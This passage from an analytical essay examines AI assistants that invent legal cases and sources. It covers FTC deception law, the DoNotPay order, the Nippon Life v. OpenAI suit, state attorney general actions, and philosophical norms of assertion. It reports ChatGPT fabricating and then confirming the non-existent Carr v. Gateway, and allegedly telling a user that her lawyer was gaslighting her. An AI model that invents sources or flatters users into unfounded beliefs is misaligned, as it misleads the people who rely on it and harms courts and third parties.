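The Commission first works out what an advertisement claims. An express claim is stated in the words, such as "hallucination-free". An implied claim is what people take from the whole advertisement, including its pictures and what it omits. vLex's remark about other tools could imply that Vincent does not hallucinate. An advertisement that shows a tenant winning a case with an assistant's help could imply that the assistant's legal answers are reliable, even if nobody in it mentions accuracy.

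To be deceptive, a claim must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. If a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A lawyer might notice that LexisNexis's promise covered only linked citations, but a tenant could reasonably take the same words to mean that the product never invents cases. The audience is part of the advertised role, so the same words can be deceptive in one market and acceptable in another.

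The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The Commission presumes that express claims are material. A promise about invented cases plainly matters to a law firm choosing a research tool, and it could also lead the firm's lawyers to check the tool's output less.

Finally, the company needs substantiation, which is evidence it must have before making a factual claim. How much it needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true and the cost of testing. These factors are similar to the error penalty. A false claim that a tool never invents cases can cause someone to lose a lawsuit, so the seller needs better evidence than a company that calls its companion a witty conversationalist.

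The lower the fabrication rate a company advertises, the more testing it needs to support the claim. Suppose it wants to advertise that its tool invents fewer than one in 500 of the cases it cites. If the true rate were exactly one in 500, the chance of finding no invented cases among 1,500 randomly chosen citations would be 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. A clean test of that size is therefore fairly good evidence for the claim. Equally good evidence for a rate below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 citations with no invented cases. No test can establish that a product is free of hallucinations, because a product with a low enough rate could still produce a clean result.

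The test must also resemble what customers do. A tool that cites famous Supreme Court cases perfectly may invent references to minor housing decisions. Charlotin treats the tests by Magesh and colleagues as a dividing line for this reason. Before their results appeared in 2024, a marketing department could have believed engineers who thought fetching documents had solved the problem, but that belief was much harder to defend afterwards.

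Companies often try to correct a bold claim in fine print. The Commission considers the overall impression, and it has long held that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A disclosure can narrow a claim if people will see and understand it. For example, a company could usefully put "Checks that every cited case exists, but not what it says" beside the main promise. A line in the terms of use saying that a "legal expert" is for entertainment contradicts the headline, and few buyers will read it. Standing warnings have weak effects on users, which supports the Commission's caution about fine print.

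Companies may lawfully exaggerate when they praise a product in terms too vague for anyone to take literally, such as "the friendliest assistant around". Lawyers call this puffery, and it doesn't include specific claims such as a stated hallucination rate. Claims such as "expert-level" are harder to classify because they sound like praise but could lead people to expect a measurable standard.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

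DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC (2025) charged that the service was not an adequate substitute for a human lawyer's expertise, as the company had claimed it was. The company had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" drafted documents and gave advice at the level of a human lawyer, and it had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

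The case follows the steps of deception law closely. The name "robot lawyer" was a claim about the product's role, and people who needed a lawyer could reasonably have acted on it. It was more than puffery because DoNotPay was selling legal documents and advice to people who might otherwise have paid a professional. The company had not run the tests needed to support the claim, so the Commission did not need to measure how often the product was wrong, which is difficult for an outsider.

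On 16 January 2025 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to approve the final order. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The FTC's summary of the case describes a broader ban on unsupported claims that the service can replace any professional, which would include an accountant.

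These terms restrict what DoNotPay may say about the service, and the published descriptions contain no maximum error rate. DoNotPay could comply by testing and improving the product, or by calling it a letter-writing helper and leaving the software unchanged. Customers might still benefit from the new name if it led them to check the letters or hire a lawyer for anything serious. The "AI nurse" experiment gives some reason to doubt it would, since people found a specialist label no more credible than ChatGPT's name.

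In Vals AI's tests, ChatGPT and three specialist products scored higher than a group of lawyers on legal research questions. That result might support the narrower claim that a product "answers research questions as well as lawyers" on similar questions. It would not support "robot lawyer", because a lawyer also asks when the offence took place, notices a deadline, and warns a client not to sue.

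### Warranties and product liability

The FTC chooses which cases to bring, and customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. They may have a claim under a state consumer-protection law or for breach of warranty. In almost every American state, the warranty rules for goods come from the Uniform Commercial Code.

A seller creates an express warranty, even without using the word "warranty", by stating a fact or making a promise that becomes part of the bargain. The claim "Every linked case exists" would probably qualify, so a law firm that bought a tool because of it and then received an invented case with a link could argue that the seller had broken its promise. A slogan like "Your personal AI companion" contains almost nothing that a court could test.

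The law also imposes warranties that sellers don't have to state. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose, which for legal research software presumably includes finding real cases. An AI companion's ordinary purpose is conversation, so a court might not consider it defective for occasionally inventing a case. This implied warranty would then hold companions to the looser standard even if no company asked for it.

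Fitness for a particular purpose depends on what the buyer needs. At the time of sale, the seller must have reason to know that need and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment to choose something suitable. A law firm that tells a sales representative it needs help with appeals, and buys the product the representative recommends, could meet this test. A tenant who downloads a companion app probably could not, because no salesperson has recommended anything and the tenant may tell the companion about the coming hearing only after signing up.

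Sellers can exclude implied warranties with conspicuous wording such as "as is". Express promises are much harder to disclaim, because courts generally disregard a disclaimer that contradicts one. But a contract can state that it contains the whole agreement, which may prevent a buyer from relying on an earlier advertisement or training session. Such a clause could prevent the lawyer who believed Eve's trainers from relying on what they said.

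These rules also may not apply to online assistants at all. The Code covers sales of goods, courts disagree about whether software used over the internet counts as goods, and someone using a free assistant hasn't bought anything. Warranty law therefore gives the most help to a paying customer who received a specific promise, and much less to a tenant who asked a free companion.

Product liability does not depend on what the maker promised, and a person hurt by a defective product can often sue without proving that the maker was careless. In most states, however, people cannot use this kind of claim to recover a purely financial loss. If a court accepted that an assistant is a product, a patient injured by an invented drug dose might have a case, but a tenant who lost a year's rent over an invented court judgment probably would not. The kind of harm matters more than the advertised role, so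 the rule would not cover most invented citations.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) is trying another route, under the laws that reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers. The insurer sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. It wants OpenAI to pay for the trouble that ChatGPT allegedly helped one of the insurer's opponents cause, though the insurer itself never asked ChatGPT for help.

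According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits with Nippon in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue again. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. She then filed 21 more motions and later used ChatGPT to bring Nippon into a second lawsuit. The judge in the first case refused to reopen it, finding that she simply had second thoughts.

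In one filing, Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision refusing to force a benefits dispute into arbitration, but no such decision exists. The reference leads to a case about unpaid overtime, and the page Dela Torre cited falls within another case, about a denied promotion. When Nippon asked ChatGPT if it was familiar with *Carr*, it said yes and gave the same reference and year. The yes alone proves little because the question had named the case, but the matching reference is strong evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT, unless ChatGPT had found Dela Torre's filing online.

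Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, assisted an abuse of the court process and practised law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

The Illinois licensing law covers people who practise law and people who hold themselves out as providing legal services. Holding oneself out in this way is close to having an advertised role. Nippon relies mainly on what ChatGPT did, and argues that OpenAI designed it to do legal research, give advice and draft documents for anyone who asked. Dela Torre had told a court that she considered ChatGPT "specifically designed to help" people without lawyers. Users can evidently give a general assistant a role that its name doesn't mention.

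Lawyers usually distinguish legal information from legal advice. Explaining how rent repayment orders work is information, while telling a particular tenant to seek one against a particular owner is advice. ChatGPT allegedly assessed Dela Torre's circumstances and helped to draft her filings. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, argues that a person who did the same would probably have practised law without a licence. Courts have not settled whether this reasoning applies to text that a program generates. Pierga also cites Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, who would judge a system by the tasks its maker designed it to perform and those it was designed to decline.

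OpenAI changed its usage policies on 29 October 2025, and Nippon says the change banned people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, which draws on Law360, describes a ban with an exception for cases where a licensed professional is involved. Nippon treats the earlier lack of a ban as evidence that OpenAI was complicit. A company that tightens its rules may therefore give its opponents an argument against its earlier conduct. Also, a policy on what users may do does not itself make the model decline their requests.

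OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no "legal knowledge or skill", as reported in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It said that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself with any tool she liked, and that the judge hearing her cases could deal with any bad arguments. But OpenAI also called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice".

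Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for describing its product as good enough to help people in court but too mindless to give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a book of legal forms is helpful but has no knowledge. But a form book cannot read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her. A "research aid" also has standards to meet, and one that invents *Carr v. Gateway* has failed at the job OpenAI described.

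In its reply, Nippon argued that OpenAI, as the maker, is responsible for its tool whether or not ChatGPT can intend anything. It later pointed to OpenAI's account of a security incident, in which the company described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. But Nippon may have chosen the wrong law. It did not rely on a separate statute, which Illinois has had since 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers that statute the obvious fit for a company. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

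A victory for Nippon would be a clumsy remedy for fabrication. *Carr* is one false citation among dozens of filings, and the licensing claim would be the same if every cited case had been real. OpenAI could obey an order by making ChatGPT refuse requests for tailored legal advice in Illinois, including those it would have answered correctly. Lawyers could presumably keep using their specialist tools, because a licensed person would stand between the product and the client. People without a lawyer would lose the most help, and two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of their court filings. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI has also been accused of practising medicine without a licence.

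### The attorneys general's suits

State attorneys general can enforce consumer-protection laws on behalf of the public, so they don't need a customer who can prove a purchase. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, comes closest to treating fabrication as false advertising. Most of it concerns violence, suicide and children's safety, but one part compares what OpenAI's advertisements show with what ChatGPT does.

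The advertisements show ChatGPT in specific roles. In one campaign it helps run a 2,000-acre farm by recording harvests, mapping seed plantings and diagnosing problems with crops. In another it helps a family tamale business with prices, computer code and staff. OpenAI has promoted its deep research feature for reports and literature reviews with citations, and Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says the advertisements it describes do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or hallucinate.

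The state contrasts this with evidence of failure, citing wrong tax advice, fines for lawyers in California, New York and Florida whose filings cited invented cases, and a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content about 45% of the time. If a court accepts that comparison, the lawyers' fines will count as evidence against the company whose product they used.

OpenAI has some plausible answers. The 45% figure concerns news and covers several companies' assistants, so it can't show how well ChatGPT keeps a farm's records. Altman's line about experts may be puffery. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes, although people see it after the advertisement has already persuaded them to use the product. Florida would have a stronger case if it tested ChatGPT on the tasks in the advertisements and counted the fabrications.

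Florida's approach shows why it is hard for a company to justify a looser standard by saying its assistant is general. The state says OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as able to do nearly anything. A company that advertises its assistant for farming, health care and research can't easily claim the tolerance people might allow a chat companion, because its advertised role includes all those jobs and it needs evidence for each.

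Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Each filed in its own courts under its own consumer-protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, presents the state's case as one about deception about safety.

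OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, would keep improving them, and wanted industry-wide policies. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Invented facts do real damage in a product that teenagers use mainly to learn, so this figure is less reassuring than the company intended.

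Invented sources are not central to these eight suits as Levy describes them. A state could win by showing that OpenAI misled parents about safety, without a court deciding how many false citations are too many. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a further suit, over cybersecurity. States may still get product changes through a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A settlement with OpenAI could in principle require it to publish its fabrication rate, which no private buyer can demand.

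### Products that promise little

This leaves an opening for a company that promises very little. Suppose it sells a companion as someone to talk to, shows only casual conversation in its advertisements, and never mentions facts. The companion then invents a Court of Appeal decision for the tenant. The company made no express claim to test and gave no express warranty to breach, and the loss is financial. If the product had been advertised as checking its citations, the same invention could support claims for deception and breach of warranty.

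A company worried about liability can therefore rewrite its website instead of improving its model. Legal vendors' slogans show how easy this is, although their products also improved over the same period. Modest claims reduce sales, which limits how far a company will go. Few law firms would pay for research software marketed as entertainment, and OpenAI could hardly advertise ChatGPT to farmers by telling them why they shouldn't trust it about crops. Companies that offer free or cheap companions are the most tempted, because their users choose the product for other reasons and are the least likely to discover an invented case.

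Regulators could still argue that a maker misleads users by staying silent. If people reasonably assume that a fluent answer with a case number comes from a real source, a maker that knows otherwise may have to tell them. The maker would point to its notice that AI can make mistakes, but whether that is enough would depend on what users understand the notice to mean.

American law also bans unfair practices, even when they involve no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Florida uses nearly the same words about ChatGPT. A maker could fairly argue that a lawyer with a database can avoid the harm by looking up any case the assistant cites. The argument is weaker for a tenant who doesn't know that assistants invent cases or where to look for a real one.

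Weighing benefit against injury resembles the calculation behind the answer threshold, except that a regulator may apply it to a whole product. Suppose the companion answers 950 casual questions, 90% of them correctly, and 50 legal questions, 70% of them correctly. If a right answer does one unit of good, a casual error one unit of harm and a legal error nine units of harm, the casual answers score 855 − 95, or 760, and the legal answers score 35 − 135, or −100. The product scores 660 overall and looks clearly beneficial, even though its legal answers do more harm than good. To act against the invented cases, a regulator would have to treat answering legal questions from memory as a separate practice.

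## The ethical case for one standard and for several

American law gives a company little reason to stop a chat companion from inventing facts if the company never promised accuracy. The company may still have a moral duty to do so. One view is that the same standard applies to every product. On other views, the standard depends on how much harm an error would do, what the maker promised, or whether users can check the facts.

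Three hypothetical cases help distinguish these answers. A legal tool gives the tenant's lawyer a Court of Appeal decision that doesn't exist. A health chatbot tells a man who takes a blood thinner that a herbal supplement is safe for him, and cites a clinical trial that nobody ran. A companion app tells the nervous tenant, "A friend of mine went to the tribunal last year and it was over in twenty minutes." The app invented the friend, but the tenant believes the story and goes to the hearing unprepared.

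### One standard for every product

If someone says that John is in his office, it is fair to ask "How do you know?" It would be odd for the speaker to reply that they never claimed to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes how philosophers have used such exchanges to argue that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it. Timothy Williamson turned this idea into the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. He compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without the authority to do so.

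Williamson's rule requires more than a high probability of being right. Suppose that before the draw in a huge lottery, someone tells the holder of one ticket, "Your ticket will lose." This is almost certainly true, but many people find it improper to state it flatly, and Williamson explains this by saying that the speaker doesn't know it. An assistant that names a case only because a name like that usually appears in that kind of sentence is in a similar position, even if it is usually right. An assistant that has retrieved the judgment has a better claim to know. (A model that reliably recalls famous cases is harder to classify, since people also know things from memory.) The rule therefore supports requiring evidence, which an answer threshold alone can't replace.

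Other philosophers think the rule is too strict. Some require only that the claim be true, and others that it be reasonable to believe. At least one philosopher instead requires certainty. The invented Court of Appeal decision breaks all these rules, so we can condemn it without settling the dispute. The rules give different results for a lucky guess, such as an invented case name that happens to match a real case, and for a well-supported claim that turns out to be false.

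None of them depends on what a product is called. They do allow guesses, because a speaker who switches to "I think" has replaced the original claim with a weaker one. Under a single standard, a companion could still offer its best guess about a case, as long as it made clear that it was guessing.

These rules were written for people, and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that they don't, because users can't sanction them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that a sanction in this sense has to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that complaints punish it. Williams and Bayne point out, however, that chatbots supply information,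 switch between stating facts and telling stories, and often defend or withdraw a statement when challenged. They classify what chatbots do as "proto-assertion", an intermediate category.

If the assistant doesn't assert anything, perhaps its maker does. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers on the subject similarly hold a chatbot's owners responsible. But unlike the father, who knows what he is asking for, a company doesn't know about the case its product has just invented. The company therefore seems less like a speaker than like someone who sends out a messenger known to make things up, which is hardly more excusable.

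For the tenant, it may not matter whether the assistant's answer counts as an assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that a sentence may pass on knowledge whenever information reliably causes it, whatever the speaker intends. An invented case isn't caused by information about a real one, so the tenant can't learn anything from it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about whether to believe AI systems' reports about themselves, argues that people who treat AI output as assertion can't coherently exempt some subjects from the usual norms. It accepts that people may trust an assistant less on some subjects than on others, so a companion could be less reliable about law than about films, but it still wouldn't be free to invent law.

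*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. This standard avoids the question of what a model believes or intends. Evaluators would judge what was feasible partly by what other systems can do, and not by the abilities of the particular system, because a company could then escape blame by deploying a weak one.

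If evaluators compared a companion only with other companions, an industry that never looked up sources could make its own carelessness the standard. Evans and colleagues recognise that systems with similar incentives may make the same false statements, and suggest that evaluators could build their own systems for comparison. Software can now look up a case reference easily, so most invented cases would count as negligent in any product with access to a database.

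A single standard can also treat some falsehoods as worse than others. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy between 0 and 1 and scoring its falsity as

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a higher a puts more weight on severe falsehoods. If a is 1, two half-truths count as much as one complete invention. If a is 3, each half-truth scores 0.125, so it takes eight. An invented case would weigh far more heavily than a slightly wrong date in a legal tool and a companion alike.

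One objection to a single standard is that people don't hold each other to one. Misremembering a court case is much worse for a barrister in court than for a friend over dinner. Several philosophers build this variation into the rule for assertion itself. Goldberg, for example, holds that assertion often requires knowledge, but that reasonable belief may be enough in some settings and certainty may be required in others.

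The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes John Turri's reply that the speech act changes with the setting, from a conjecture to an assertion to a guarantee, while the standard for each stays the same. On this view, the friend at dinner was only conjecturing. Listeners can usually tell this from the friend's tone and the occasion, but a companion and a legal tool may print exactly the same sentence. In the "AI nurse" experiment, people took a general chatbot's advice as seriously as a specialist's. If a companion is only conjecturing, it needs to put that in words.

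Evans and colleagues also question whether leniency towards people should extend to machines. It may be cheaper to monitor an AI system's statements than a person's, and a system's freedom to lie seems less worth protecting. One system could also mislead millions of people. But they don't want the same standard for every use. They expect users to want different standards for legal information and television recommendations, and suggest a minimum that could apply to all commercial uses.

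### Standards set by the stakes

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that, because no amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

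The moral reasoning behind the answer threshold rests on what philosophers call "inductive risk", the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. An assistant takes this risk whenever it states a fact. A health chatbot should need much stronger evidence to tell a man on blood thinners that a supplement is safe than to tell him who directed a film.

Some of Rudner's opponents thought scientists could avoid these value judgments by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is. An assistant could do the same by telling the tenant that there is a 70% chance *Rakusen* settles the point, and letting the tenant decide whether to rely on it. Rudner replies that anyone who reports a probability of 70% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. This is a fair point about language models, which often state the wrong probability. But reporting 70% when the correct figure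 is 65% will usually do less harm than naming the wrong case with no caveat, so stating uncertainty still has an advantage.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a stronger reason why experts can't leave all these judgments to others. It discusses experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify borderline growths on slides of the rats' livers, and their choices affected how dangerous dioxin appeared. Later, scientists had to decide whether the results showed a dose below which dioxin was safe. Countries that assumed such a dose existed set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not. A regulator who sees only the final figures can't correct for every earlier judgment.

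A legal tool also makes choices that its users never see, such as which search results to discard, which passage to use and whether to mention a doubt in its summary. A confidence figure at the end doesn't let the tenant undo those choices, so the maker has to consider the harm they could do. Douglas adds that people tend to act on what scientists tell them, which makes scientists responsible for foreseeable errors. Software that a company sells as a legal expert has some of the same authority over its users.

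Douglas limits this argument. The harm an error would do can affect how much evidence is enough, but it can't serve as evidence. Low stakes may justify a companion in guessing, but they give it no reason to think that a particular case exists. Douglas also thinks scientists need not weigh practical harm where an error could have no effect outside their research. Wrong answers to some questions put to a companion would also have no practical effect, so an approach based only on stakes would tolerate some inventions.

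A stricter standard also has a drawback. Scientists who demand stronger evidence of harm from a given experiment will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. To reduce both errors, they need a better experiment. Similarly, the maker of an assistant can reduce both kinds of error by adding a database lookup, but not by making the standard stricter.

If stakes determine the standard, however, the product's name seems irrelevant, since people ask companion apps serious questions too. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each input a "risk budget", the highest acceptable rate of bad answers among those a user would see if the model answered that input repeatedly. A question about blood thinners could have a small budget in every app. A question's wording can also affect the danger. In tests of medical advice, *Beyond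 Accuracy* (2026) found far more risky language in answers to prompts that raised urgency or asked how to manage a condition.

The advertised role can still help when a question doesn't reveal its stakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 9 units if the question is serious and 1 if it is casual, and a right answer is worth 1 either way. If q is the chance that the question is serious, the expected penalty is 1 + 8q, and the answer threshold is

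(1 + 8q)/(2 + 8q).

If 5% of unclear questions to a companion are serious, its threshold is about 0.58. If 90% of unclear questions to a legal tool are serious, its threshold is about 0.89. Once the tenant mentions a hearing next week, the question is almost certainly serious, and both products need a threshold of about 0.9. On this account, the role gives only a starting estimate, and a maker who keeps using it after the user has revealed the stakes is ignoring better information.

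### Standards set by what the maker promised

A promise can give one company a duty that another company selling the same model lacks. *Promising* (Scanlon, 1998) describes two explanations of why people should keep promises. One is that promising is a useful or fair social practice whose rules people ought to follow. The other is that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations are disappointed.

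*The value of a promise* (1992) distinguishes theories based on the expectations a promise creates from theories based on what people do in reliance on it. The difference affects who can complain about a "hallucination-free" legal tool. A lawyer who believed the slogan but found the invented case before using it had an expectation disappointed. A lawyer who filed the case because of the slogan also relied on it and was harmed as a result. A lawyer who never believed the slogan and checked everything has little complaint under either theory, though the firm may have paid more for the tool because of the slogan.

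Whether a disclaimer can cancel the duty depends on the kind of duty. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) discuss Scanlon's example of a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The other person would have kept quiet anyway, but the promise assures the man of this. Under what Scanlon calls Principle F, someone who deliberately gives such assurance must do what they led the other person to expect, unless that person releases them or they have a special justification. Weaker principles apply when someone has merely raised an expectation, and a warning may then be enough to meet the duty.

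If "hallucination-free" is a promise, a company can't escape it by telling customers in training to verify everything, but a prominent warning before the sale might be enough if the slogan only raises expectations. Much AI marketing falls between a promise and a slogan of that kind. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares companies' descriptions of chatbots with their warnings. Microsoft likened its new Bing to a "research assistant, personal planner, and creative partner", and elsewhere told users to double-check the facts before acting on them, even though people hire research assistants partly so that they don't have to check every fact themselves.

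This approach explains much of the anger at Galactica, whose maker had promised scientists relevant references. It could also apply to companions, which are marketed as trustworthy. A company that markets a fictional character with an invented past has not promised that the character's stories are true, but if it advertises a friend who will "always be straight with you", the invented story about the tribunal breaks that promise.

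Under a theory based only on promises, a company can lower its duty by promising less. A clause like the one that called Copilot a product for "entertainment purposes" would then permit fabrication. The companies with the least reliable models would also have the strongest incentive to disclaim everything.

Defenders of this approach can add a minimum standard that no disclaimer removes, but they can't base it on the company's promise, because the company has promised nothing. One possible basis is that each answer invites reliance. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that states the time of a meeting without access to a calendar. Regardless of the terms of use, the flat statement implies that the model is in a position to know.

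G. E. Moore noticed that it sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true. A disclaimer can clash with an assistant's answer in a similar way, depending on how much it retracts. "AI can make mistakes" is like a preface in which an author admits that the book probably contains errors, which is compatible with standing behind each page. A company comes much closer to Moore's sentence when its assistant confidently gives a case name and reference number, while a clause that users are unlikely to see tells them not to rely on any answer.

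Another reason for a minimum standard is that fabrication can harm people who never agreed to the disclaimer. An invented case wastes the other side's and the court's time, and an invented trial may misuse a real scientist's name. A user who clicks "accept" can't waive these people's interests. Wachter and colleagues also worry that the plausible, subtle errors in "careless speech" gradually damage public knowledge. They found that duties to tell the truth in European law mostly cover particular sectors, professions or state institutions, and they propose a new duty for companies that provide general-purpose models and for the commercial applications built on them. They consider subtle errors more dangerous than obvious hallucinations, so a ban on invented sources would address only part of their concern.

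### Standards set by the user's ability to check

The earlier arithmetic on undetected errors showed that products for casual users may need more caution than products for professionals. Goldberg's account of assertion can support this on ethical grounds. Goldberg thinks the evidence a speaker needs to assert something depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably assume they all understand, including what the listeners need to know and how easy it is to get good information on the subject.

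A legal publisher and a law firm both know that lawyers are supposed to look up cases, so a legal research tool might reasonably offer a long list of possible authorities for the lawyer to check. The maker of a companion assistant can't assume that a tenant who asks it about the law will know to check, because the tenant may not know that assistants invent cases. If the companion names a case, the tenant may reasonably assume that someone or something has checked that it exists.

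But the person harmed by a fabrication is often not the person who could have checked it. If the tenant's lawyer files the invented case without looking it up, the tenant may lose the claim. A maker that relaxes its standard for professional customers is relying on checks that lawyers sometimes fail to do and that their clients can't do themselves. The ability to check also depends on the claim. Almost anyone can search for the title of a clinical trial, but few people can judge whether a real trial supports the advice.

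Evans and colleagues suggest that users could also check an answer by asking the assistant whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the answer misleading. They call this "truthfulness amplification". The method works best if the assistant's errors on different questions are at least partly independent and the assistant doesn't lie to defend an earlier mistake.

Real assistants have not consistently corrected their fabrications when questioned. Copilot corrected the false reference it had given Judge Gethin, but ChatGPT confirmed the non-existent *Carr v. Gateway*. A tenant who can only check by asking the same assistant again can't tell whether the second answer is reliable.

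### The four standards applied to the three cases

| Standard | Invented case in a legal tool | Invented trial in a health chat | Invented anecdote in a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | Wrong | Wrong, even if the advice is right | Wrong unless the user understands that it is fiction |
| Stakes | Serious, because a claim may depend on it | Serious, because the user may act on it | Minor as small talk, serious if it affects how the tenant prepares |
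| Promise | Worse if the vendor promised real cases | Depends on how the company sells the chatbot | Wrong if the company promised honesty |
| Ability to check | Less serious if lawyers reliably look up cases | Serious, because few users can judge the evidence | Serious, because there is nothing to look up |

All four approaches can condemn the invented case in the legal tool, but for different reasons. If the lawyer discovers at once that the case doesn't exist, almost no harm results, so someone who cares only about stakes or checking will consider it a small failure. A believer in a single standard will still object that the tool stated something without any basis, and a customer who paid for real cases will still feel cheated.

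If the supplement happens to be safe, the health chatbot's advice was true and the man comes to no harm. That doesn't make the invented trial acceptable, even if only stakes matter, because the maker has to judge the risk before anyone knows the outcome. A chatbot that invents evidence when it has none will give many other people the same kind of assurance about supplements that aren't safe.

Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that everyone in the debate accepts exceptions, such as breaking the norm to save a life. But a chatbot can urge a reluctant patient to go to hospital, and explain the real danger, without inventing a trial to persuade them. Building such exceptions into a product would also be risky, since a model that misjudged an emergency would mislead people who were never in danger.

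The companion's story about its friend is the hardest case, because fiction is part of what such apps sell. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that all chatbot conversation is make-believe, in which the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within the fiction. This view does not necessarily excuse the story. Mallory wants to explain how people can gain real knowledge of the world from chatbots, and if a make-believe conversation can inform people, it can also misinform them.

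Evans and colleagues accept fiction when the audience knows it is fiction, for instance because the assistant has announced a story. They add that the announcement covers only what listeners would naturally take to be part of the story, so it typically wouldn't excuse a falsehood a week later. A sign-up notice that the companion is a fictional character therefore doesn't clearly cover what it says about real tribunals months later, when the tenant is asking for reassurance about a real hearing.

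The maker might instead defend the story as a white lie. The story calms the tenant only if the tenant believes it, so labeling it as fiction would spoil the benefit. Evans and colleagues would consider a few tightly controlled exceptions, and suggest that the system might have to be truthful about when it may say false things. A user could agree in advance to a companion that sometimes makes up stories about its day, but it is hard to see why that agreement should cover a claim about how long hearings last. The companion could comfort the tenant just as well by offering to go through what happens at a tribunal.

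### A ban on invented sources, with thresholds that vary

A compromise is to ban every assistant from inventing sources but let the answer threshold for other claims vary. No maker can guarantee that a model never invents anything, so in practice the ban would require a procedure, such as finding a source before naming it. This resembles the negligence standard, which is based on what AI systems could feasibly have avoided. One danger Evans and colleagues see in truthfulness rules is that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what is true. The ban reduces this danger because it is usually easier to settle whether a court decision exists than, for example, what effects a minimum wage has.

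People who want a single standard would agree with the ban but object to the varying thresholds if these let a companion flatly state something it is only 60% sure of. The disagreement mostly disappears if the companion has to hedge such answers, because a hedged answer is a conjecture and Turri's stricter rule for assertion doesn't apply to it. Makers could then vary how readily an assistant guesses while keeping one standard for when it may present something as known.

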